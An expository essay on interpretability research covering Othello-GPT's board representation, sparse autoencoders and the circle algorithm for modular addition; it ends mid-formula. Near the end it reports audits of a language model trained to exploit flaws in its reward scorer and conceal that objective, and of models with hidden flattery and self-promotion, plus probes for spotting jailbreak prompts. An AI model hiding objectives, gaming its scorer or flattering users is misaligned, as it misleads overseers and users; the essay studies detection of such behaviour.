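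The evidence strongly supports the weak version for reading, and supports it for writing in a good number of tested cases. It counts against the strong version if that version requires every feature to be a single direction. Allowing features to occupy small subspaces accounts for the circles, but not the onions or Smith's search example, and it makes the hypothesis harder to test. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers drop the general question and instead specify the model, layer, feature and data each time, and whether they are claiming that the feature can be read or that the model uses it. Changing only the feature can reverse the conclusion, as it did for a network trained on the board game Othello.

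## A recorded disagreement about the Othello board

In 2022 a team led by Kenneth Li trained a small transformer to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello, then looked for a representation of the board inside it. Two researchers disagreed about how the network encoded the board, and by one account they stated their disagreement before anyone knew the answer.

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can recolour discs several squares away, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

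### A network that never saw the board

For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) generated 20 million games by picking legal moves at random. Their network, Othello-GPT, received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with no indication that E3 and E4 are neighbouring squares. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02 per cent.

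They then trained a probe for each square to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Even in the best layer, linear probes were wrong 20.4 per cent of the time, compared with 27.6 per cent in the same layer of an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the untrained network.

A powerful probe might work out the board by itself from a record of the moves, so Li's team also adjusted the network's activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce.

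Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". This was evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, because the network clearly used the representation but linear probes could not decode it.

### Two expectations

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Neel Nanda writes that he had expected a linear representation of some simpler features, but that the interventions seemed to be moderate evidence against it. He adds that the question was "genuinely in doubt".

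As support, Nanda mentions a separate discussion between Chris Olah and Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors. As Nanda understood it, Olah had registered a prediction that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation was truly nonlinear. This is better evidence than an expectation reconstructed later, because the two men committed to different answers. But Nanda heard about the discussion second-hand and published his account after finding the answer.

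He also gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate how surprised either man should have been. For example, if Olah had given a linear representation an 80 per cent chance and Wattenberg 20 per cent, the surprisal of finding one would have been 0.32 bits for Olah and 2.32 bits for Wattenberg.

Nanda found the answer in a weekend, after noticing a neuron that was active on every other move. On black's turns, it responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2, and on white's turns, to the same pattern with the colours swapped. In both cases, D1 held the opponent's disc and E2 the current player's. Nanda guessed that the network might be recording whose disc was on each square rather than the disc's colour, and trained separate linear probes on black's turns and white's turns. Both were highly accurate, and each was nearly the negative of the other.

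### Why a linear probe cannot read colour

Suppose the network stores two numbers. The first, p, is 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The second, m, is 1 if a certain disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Together they determine the disc's colour:

| Whose turn | Whose disc | (p, m) | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Own | (1, 1) | Black |
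| Black | Opponent's | (1, −1) | White |
| White | Own | (−1, 1) | White |
| White | Opponent's | (−1, −1) | Black |

A linear probe for colour calculates ap + bm + c, and has to give a positive number for black and a negative one for white. Adding its outputs for the two black rows gives

(a + b + c) + (−a − b + c) = 2c,

so c must be positive. But the two white rows also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both. Computer scientists call this pattern exclusive or, or XOR. Reading ownership is easy by comparison, since the probe only has to look at m.

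A linear probe could get three of the four rows right, but ordinary training doesn't achieve that. If the rows are equally common, the examples cancel out and training drives all three weights to zero, so the probe does no better than chance.

This accounts for most of the failure that Li's team observed. On average over a game, about 34 of the 64 squares are occupied. A probe that always identified the occupied squares but picked their colours at random would be wrong on about 27 per cent of squares, close to the result for the untrained network. The error rate for the trained network was 20.4 per cent, only a little better.

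A nonlinear probe needs just two hidden neurons to recover the colour from p and m:

ReLU(p + m − 1) + ReLU(−p − m − 1).

This is 1 for both black rows and 0 for both white rows. Nanda suspected that Li's probes had learned something similar, which would make Olah's prediction correct.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, confirmed the result more carefully, so Wattenberg helped to establish the answer he had reportedly not expected. Linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for linear probes for colour. The team changed a disc's owner by adding a direction to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, about as few as Li's more complicated method. They also found attention heads, the components that move information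 between positions in a sequence, that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

The original measurements are still correct, because colour isn't linearly readable. They were misleading only as evidence about how the network encodes the board, since Li's team had tested for colour, the feature a person would naturally choose.

### The board and its encoding

The Othello results could have surprised people either because the network had a model of the board at all or because its model of the board was linear.

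Few people who knew the earlier work should have been surprised that Othello-GPT had a model of the board. In 2021 Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess moves and found that it predicted legal moves accurately and seemed to track the board. Li's team cited this as a major motivation for their own study. Li wrote in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, published in The Gradient, that it was "not a totally surprising fact" that Othello-GPT's moves agreed with the rules.

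One reader commented on Nanda's post that people should have assumed such a network would model its world, since even old word vectors contained rough maps. The reader saw no real division between complicated statistics and a world model. Nanda replied that the two are fundamentally different, because a world model is an algorithm with causal links and moving parts. A network that has memorised which word tends to follow which has no such algorithm. But Nanda was not very surprised either, and had already written in the post that transformers could obviously do more than pick up correlations.

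Some researchers had argued in print that training on sequences alone was inherently limiting, so the board model should have surprised them. Li's team cited a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller as an example. There was also a technical reason for doubt. A programmer would update the board after each move, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers and games can last up to 60 moves, so it can't use a separate layer for each move. Nanda noted that it wasn't obvious how a transformer could calculate the board at all.

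The network's near-perfect legal play should still have made an internal model of the board seem likely, because the legal moves depend on the board and whose turn it is, and there are far too many possible games to memorise. The probes and interventions added evidence that the network had an explicit record of each square and used it.

The linear encoding was the riskier prediction because, although there were general reasons to expect it, the best available experiment seemed to show the opposite. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) called the exchange perhaps the strongest evidence yet for linear representation "from a Popperian perspective". The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory gains support by passing tests it could have failed. Olah had made the correct prediction and was on the team that published this assessment, but the reasoning is sound.

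In hindsight, "mine" and "theirs" are the natural features. The rules treat both colours alike, so a network that predicts moves for both players can use the same neurons for each. Someone who had thought of this before the experiment could have predicted that the colour probes would fail and the ownership probes would succeed. As far as the published accounts show, even Olah didn't name the feature in his prediction.

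Counting every such rescue as a success is risky, because the hypothesis may be unfalsifiable if researchers can always try another feature after a linear probe fails. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity. In Othello-GPT, the interventions, the neuron on D1 and E2, and the alternating attention heads all support ownership as the feature, so the case for it is stronger than the probe's accuracy alone would make it.

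### More models, and many small rules

Later studies made it less likely that the linear board was an accident of one training run. Dean Hazineh and colleagues could read the board with a linear probe even from a single-layer version of the model, a result that *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes as surprising.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. With the full set of random games, each model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. Prior training on ordinary text often made the models worse at the game.

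Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into another's, rather than probing each square. They report that the models had learned very similar features, and that the mapping reached up to 99 per cent accuracy without any paired examples. They consider this much stronger evidence for a board model than the earlier studies provided. The similarity does show that the result isn't peculiar to one architecture. But models trained on the same games might also match because they learned the same patterns in the order of moves, so the interventions remain better evidence that a network uses the board.

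The 192 linear directions, three for each square, also turned out to have a simpler description. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) used Smolensky's scheme for binding words to roles, with squares as the roles and "mine", "theirs" and "empty" as the words. Their probe learned one vector for each square and one for each state, and combined them to read the board. It matched the 99 per cent accuracy of separate linear probes with a little over half as many parameters, and they could recover the separate probes from it. The earlier finding was correct but incomplete, because it treated each square as unrelated to the others.

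Researchers have also asked whether Othello-GPT applies one general rule for trapping discs, as a programmer's code would, or many special ones. In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that it had learned a "bag of heuristics". One neuron, for example, implements a rule about a single row: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent.

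Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to measure how common such neurons are. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron, with each prediction of its activation based on at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

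They then switched off the neurons that detected one particular way of making a square legal. For squares outside the central sixteen, this almost eliminated the move's probability in 7.7 per cent of the positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The tenfold difference suggests that the neurons do what the trees describe, but the move's probability usually did not fall that far, so the network must have other ways of finding the move.

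There were signs of this in 2023. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, all the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most squares are full and most of the empty ones are legal, so shortcuts may be enough to predict legal moves. Yet changing the board representation in late positions changed the predicted moves, which suggests that the network uses both the board and the shortcuts.

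The shortcuts may also cause errors. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, whereas Li's team had counted only its top choice. This total rises as the game goes on and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58.

The network cannot loop over the squares as a program would, so one would arguably expect it to model the board with many local rules, though these may sound less impressive than one general rule. Nobody seems to have recorded a prediction about this.

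### How much one toy network can show

Othello-GPT is enough to refute the claim that a network trained only to predict the next symbol can never build a usable model of what produced the sequence, since a single counterexample can disprove a claim that something is impossible.

Finding a linear representation in Othello-GPT is much weaker evidence for a claim about networks in general. Suppose hypothesis A says that networks almost always use linear representations, with a 90 per cent chance of finding one in Othello-GPT, and hypothesis B says that they do so about half the time. Finding one favours A by a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which would raise a reader's probability for A from 50 to 64 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but no single success could favour A by more than a factor of two, because B already gives it a 50 per cent chance.

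Othello is also unusually favourable to a tidy world model, because the board contains everything the network needs to find the legal moves and the network has nothing else to learn. Nanda estimated that the board takes up about 128 of the 512 available dimensions, a large share. A language model has many other uses for its dimensions and can often rely on simpler tricks. For example, it could produce a plausible chess move by looking up where a piece last moved instead of tracking the whole board.

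With the same design and task, Othello-GPT can learn a much less reliable board from different training data. Li's team trained another copy on about 140,000 games between people, most of them strong players. Its top move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, and the best nonlinear probes misread 9.4 per cent of squares. According to Cao and colleagues, Keyon Vafa and colleagues later found that a network trained on such games could accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When they replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. The human games were far fewer and far less varied than the random ones, and it is unclear which difference mattered more.

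## Readable features from sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a property that researchers chose beforehand, which is why Kenneth Li's team, who chose disc colour, missed the linear board in Othello-GPT. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require this choice. It is a second network that learns a long list of directions from a layer's activations, without labels, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of those directions. Researchers then try to work out what each direction represents.

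### How the method works

In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder takes a layer's activation vector x and calculates

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ),

which has one number for each direction on the list. A decoder then tries to rebuild x:

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ is the amount of it in x. The list is usually much longer than x, so many different sums would rebuild x equally well. To choose among them, training minimises

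L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the error in reconstructing x. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows as more directions are used and is scaled by λ.

Suppose the list contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the offsets are zero, and x = (3, 4). Three units of the first direction plus four of the second rebuild x exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Five units of the third direction also rebuild it exactly, with a penalty of 5λ, so the description with one direction has the lower loss. But the penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how much of the direction is present. With λ = 1, using a units of the third direction gives a loss of (5 − a)² + a, which is lowest at a = 4.5 rather than 5.

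A top-k autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest encoder outputs. If the encoder in the example takes dot products with the three directions, its outputs are 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1 it keeps the 5 and rebuilds (3, 4) exactly. OpenAI used this rule on GPT-4 in 2024, and *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies it to a transformer trained on brain recordings.

Researchers call each entry on the list a feature, although they disagree about how many entries are properties that the original network represents. To interpret an entry, they read the passages where fᵢ is highest and check which next words dᵢ makes more likely. The second check is partly independent of the first, because the autoencoder is trained without using the model's output. For long lists, a language model writes the descriptions.

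Researchers can also clamp a feature, which means fixing fᵢ at a chosen value α while the model runs. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the procedure, which adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The result simplifies to the linear representation hypothesis's formula for changing a concept, with dᵢ as the direction and α as the new amount.

### From the visual cortex to Claude

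The idea came from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small patterns that could rebuild patches of natural photographs with only a few patterns active at a time. They found short, slanted edges, much like those that simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to. The principal components of such patches, the directions along which the patches vary most, spread across the whole patch and mostly look nothing like the patterns the cells respond to.

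Sanjeev Arora's team applied sparse coding to word vectors in 2018, and Zeyu Yun, Olshausen and colleagues applied it to transformer activations in 2021. In 2022, Anthropic's "Toy Models of Superposition" listed this kind of method as one of three ways to find features hidden by superposition. By then, a forecaster had good reason to expect such methods to find at least some readable directions.

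Bricken's team trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features each, and the team studied one with 4,096 in detail. Those 4,096 included features for DNA sequences and legal language. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes another feature, which was active on the word "God" and made "bless", "forbid", "damn" and "zilla" more likely to come next. The automatic description of the neuron that contributed most to this feature was about non-English text with accented letters.

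The features depended on how many the autoencoder could learn. With room for 512, it learned one feature for the word "the" in mathematical writing. With room for 16,384, it learned separate ones for "the" in machine learning, in complex analysis, and in topology and abstract algebra. This fits a hierarchy of topics, but it makes it hard to say how many features the network has. The team also compared the features with those of a second model trained on the same text. The typical feature's activations had a correlation of 0.72 with those of its closest match in the other model, so many features were not specific to one model. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose later found that autoencoders trained on the same data can still learn different features.

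At about the same time, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). In small Pythia models, they found that autoencoder features scored higher on automated tests of interpretability than directions from other methods, including principal components.

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they held this feature's activation far above its normal range, the model described itself as the bridge.

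### Sparsity against principal components

The best evidence that these results surprised anyone is a comment in an online discussion by a researcher who had come to the field from mathematics. They wrote that, even if superposition were real, they would have expected principal components to give better results for the most important features. They were struck that the top autoencoder features were much easier to interpret than the top components. They gave no probability and wrote this after seeing the results, but people have little reason to pretend they had been wrong. The expectation was reasonable, since earlier work had found the principal components of the image classifier AlexNet easier to interpret than its neurons.

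The theory of superposition, however, favours sparse methods over principal component analysis. Principal components must be at right angles, so there can't be more of them than dimensions. Suppose a layer stores five features in two dimensions, as the corners of a regular pentagon, and one feature is active at a time, at strength 1, each equally often. The activations then have a variance of ½ along every line in the plane, so principal component analysis can't single out the features' directions. A sparse method with five entries can find all five. Someone who believed in superposition and knew the 1996 result should have expected sparsity to work better, at least for rare features. It was less clear which method would work better for the broadest features, which account for much of the variation.

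Another participant in the discussion thought the result had been reasonably, though not totally, predictable. They also objected that each autoencoder feature explains only a tiny part of what the model does, so a fair comparison would be based on how much of the model a person understands after the same amount of work with each method. They thought both methods explain almost nothing by that standard. The mathematician granted that the result may partly reflect what people find easy to read, since a concept that is only occasionally present is easier to name than one that is always present to some degree.

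### Readable features in random networks

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so it can be used to test whether readable features must come from training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained top-k autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. One was the model before training. Others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the vectors that represent input and output tokens.

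For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write an explanation of each. They then gave the same model passages with some tokens marked and had it judge whether the marks fitted the explanation. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

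In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. In a control version, each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, so no word had a consistent representation. This version did little better than guessing.

The control helps to explain the result. An ordinary random network still gives each token the same starting vector every time. Suppose a sparse list z of token properties produces the input through a matrix D, so that x = Dz. A random layer W turns this into

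Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the sparse list is the same, so an autoencoder can still find it. Real layers also contain nonlinearities, but in Heap's toy experiments random networks preserved or even increased sparse structure. A feature found this way might respond to the word "serendipity" and nothing else. The explanation "the word serendipity" would be accurate and get a high score.

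Features from random networks lack abstraction. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent broader ideas, but in random models it generally stayed low. Random-network features also play no part in any useful computation, because the network's predictions are equally poor whether it uses its own activations or the autoencoder's copy.

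The finding shows that a high average explanation score does little to distinguish a large trained network from a random one, so the score's likelihood ratio on that question is close to 1. It does not show that features from trained models are meaningless, as Heap and colleagues note. Other measurements do separate trained networks from random ones. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing transformer than from a random one. Bricken's team had also found a clear difference in explanation scores between trained and random versions of their one-layer model, which fits Heap's data, where the gap was wider in the smallest models than in the largest.

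Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version the decoder directions were random and fixed, in another the encoder was, and in a third the decoder directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. On activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these versions came close to ordinary autoencoders:

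| Measure | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Precise edits to the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The autoencoder could therefore learn a lot within the limit, so the test is stronger evidence that the measures are weak than that autoencoders learn little.

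Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation. Three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, the top-k type, found 43 per cent.

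This was a hard test. Under a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, recovering the features takes roughly 20 × ln(3,200/20) ≈ 101 dimensions, times a constant, and only 100 were available. But the directions could be recovered, since the top-k autoencoder found 99.9 per cent of the features when all were equally common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

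### Competition from simpler tools

If autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or basketball players. It compared probes trained on autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B with five standard methods trained directly on the model's activations.

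To make the comparison fair, the study simulated a practitioner who picks the best method for each task on one set of examples and then measures it on another. It tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the practitioner's options improved the final result. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The probes also didn't help on average when examples were scarce, one answer was much more common than the other, or some labels were wrong. They often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French.

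An earlier Anthropic study reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes on one data set. It used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni's team had used only the last token. When the team tried the Anthropic approach on 60 tasks, the share won by autoencoder probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent once the competing probes could also use the whole text, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak comparison. The team had also revised its own findings in this way, writing in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that its results had become "substantially more negative" since an earlier post.

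Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for detecting 500 concepts and for steering a model's answers towards them. The concepts came from published labels for the features of Gemma's autoencoders. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one made the whole score zero. The main results, averaged over two layers in each of two Gemma models, were:

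| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

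Difference in means is a very simple method that takes the average activation vector of texts containing a concept and subtracts the average of texts without it. It beat the autoencoders on both tasks. Even a word-counting method detected concepts better than an autoencoder feature chosen by its label.

In the two autoencoder rows, choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels explain most of the detection gap. The same change did not improve steering. Autoencoders also beat the first principal component on both tasks, which fits the earlier evidence for sparsity. However, that component was computed from the texts containing each concept rather than from a general sample.

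Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebutted the steering result in May 2026. They labelled features using question tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. In several subjects these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting. They had selected features partly for their effect on the model's output, but dropping that criterion made only a modest difference. A feature's response to text was therefore a good guide to its effect on the model, which they found surprising. The result applies to the best-labelled features, and the concepts were different from the original 500, but it shows that some autoencoder features steer well, which was not visible in AxBench's average.

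### A prediction that failed at DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test that they had expected autoencoders to do well on. The task was to detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguised their requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

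The researchers expected a probe limited to a few meaningful autoencoder features to handle new kinds of prompts better than an ordinary linear probe, because it would have to rely on the concepts that mattered rather than on accidental patterns in the training prompts. Instead, the ordinary probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, while a probe with about 20 features fit the training set well but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. A single feature could not fit even the training set well. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

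Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. When the team trained ordinary linear probes on its reconstructed activations, AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on the new prompts.

Smith and colleagues wrote that they were surprised by how poorly the autoencoder probes performed and how well the linear ones did. They reported what they had expected at the same time as the results, but they had little reason to exaggerate their earlier optimism because they had invested heavily in autoencoders. The team moved its basic research away from autoencoders, partly because of other negative results from the same period.

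In hindsight, the researchers were less sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have outperformed a probe, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. One reader of the post suggested that the model might have its own, slightly different notion of harm. A probe trained on human labels would find the human notion, while an autoencoder might correctly find the model's. Predicting whether the model will refuse a request would test this better than predicting how people label the request.

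Marks, who had helped find the truth direction in language models, argued in the discussion that the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If they don't, even a perfect list of features would not help, and the result counts more against interpretability in general than against autoencoders. A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is a concept people need to detect, so a large gap still counts against the method. Both points are reasonable, and the experiment is good evidence about whether the features are useful but weaker evidence about whether they are real.

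### When nobody knows what to look for

The tasks in these comparisons all begin with a known concept. *Position* (2025) argues that these are the wrong tasks for judging autoencoders, whose strength is discovering concepts that nobody has specified. A researcher might use them to look for unexpected biases in a model or unknown factors that predict patients' health.

Even the negative studies contain examples of this. Smith's team noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless data set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. The team corrected the data before running the comparison, and this correction also helped the linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature that separated human writing from ChatGPT's responded mainly to punctuation. It could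 tell them apart because the AI texts in the data set more often ended with a full stop. They used another feature to find many ungrammatical sentences that a standard data set had labelled grammatical.

The researchers later found the same flaws with ordinary probes, a simpler tool, and concluded that autoencoders had no special advantage. But by then they knew what the flaws were, which made them easier to find. A fair test of discovery needs investigators who don't already know the answer.

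In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that had scored its answers during training, an objective the model would not admit to. Four teams then audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, using methods that included autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary conversation with the model. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. The audit showed that autoencoders could help uncover a hidden objective, but not that they were necessary. Marks later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative, so the task was easier than it had first seemed.

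*AuditBench* (2026) repeated the exercise on many models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, using an AI agent as the investigator and giving it one extra tool at a time. Autoencoders helped little on any type of model. The most successful tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that examine a model's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in one group of models but made almost no difference in another.

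This is the most direct evidence so far against the claim that autoencoders are especially good for discovery. However, an agent may use an autoencoder less skilfully than an experienced researcher would, and some of these behaviours show up in ordinary conversation, which favours tools that need only conversation. A behaviour that almost never appears in the model's answers would be a better test of methods that examine the model's internals.

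How disappointing these results are depends on what people expected. Marks thinks many were excited because they saw autoencoders as a step towards a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents, which they could then check for danger. He thinks it is reasonable for them to change their minds substantially. He had seen the method as a sophisticated form of clustering, loosely tied to the model's mechanisms, and has quoted his own April 2024 note that a rough understanding of models might already be enough for useful safety work. The experiments on random networks and artificial features are strong evidence against the hope for a complete list, but much weaker evidence against the claim that sparse methods find many readable directions. That claim was also easier to predict from the 1996 work on vision.

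## Algorithms found inside networks

In a few cases, researchers have worked out how a network calculates one feature from another, in enough detail that a programmer could write down the procedure. Even a complete list of the network's features would not explain this. A procedure is harder to predict than a readable direction, because many different procedures can give the same answers.

### Adding on a circle

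Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised those pairs, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Alethea Power and colleagues had described this delayed jump, known as grokking, in 2022.

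Nanda's team found that the network turns addition into rotation, just as one can add days by moving around a circle of weekdays. The method is easier to follow modulo 5, where each step from one number to the next is a turn of w = 72 degrees around a circle. To add a = 4 and b = 3, the network starts with the cosine and sine of each number's angle, which are (0.31, −0.95) for 4 and (−0.81, −0.59) for 3. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

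cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The result is (−0.81, 0.59), the position of the number 2. This is correct, since 4 + 3 = 7 and 7 − 5 = 2.

The last step compares this point with the position of every possible answer c. The dot product of the two is cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 for the right answer and smaller for all the others:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
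|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 72° | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Steps of 144° | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The second row repeats the calculation on a circle with larger steps. The wrong answers that come close on one circle differ from those that come close on the other, so adding the two rows widens the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one from 0.69 to 2.5.

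Modulo 113, a single circle is barely enough, because the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The team's main network used five circles, with steps of 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. The sum of five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

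Knowing the algorithm also changed the team's view of grokking, because they could measure how well the five frequencies worked on their own at each point in training. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built the rotation algorithm over the next 8,000, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped later, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers that were interfering with the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues describe this timing as surprising, since the network had seemed to learn the algorithm at the jump.

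### Whether the mathematics gave it away

Nanda and colleagues also call the periodic patterns in the network surprising, but nobody seems to have recorded a forecast of what they would find. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the network's method a "clever algorithm" and compares it with the way people add.

A mathematician would have more reason to expect it. Suppose we want a function that turns modular addition into multiplication, so that f(a+b) = f(a)f(b). Apart from the function that is always zero, the only solutions are

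f(a) = cos(wa) + i sin(wa),

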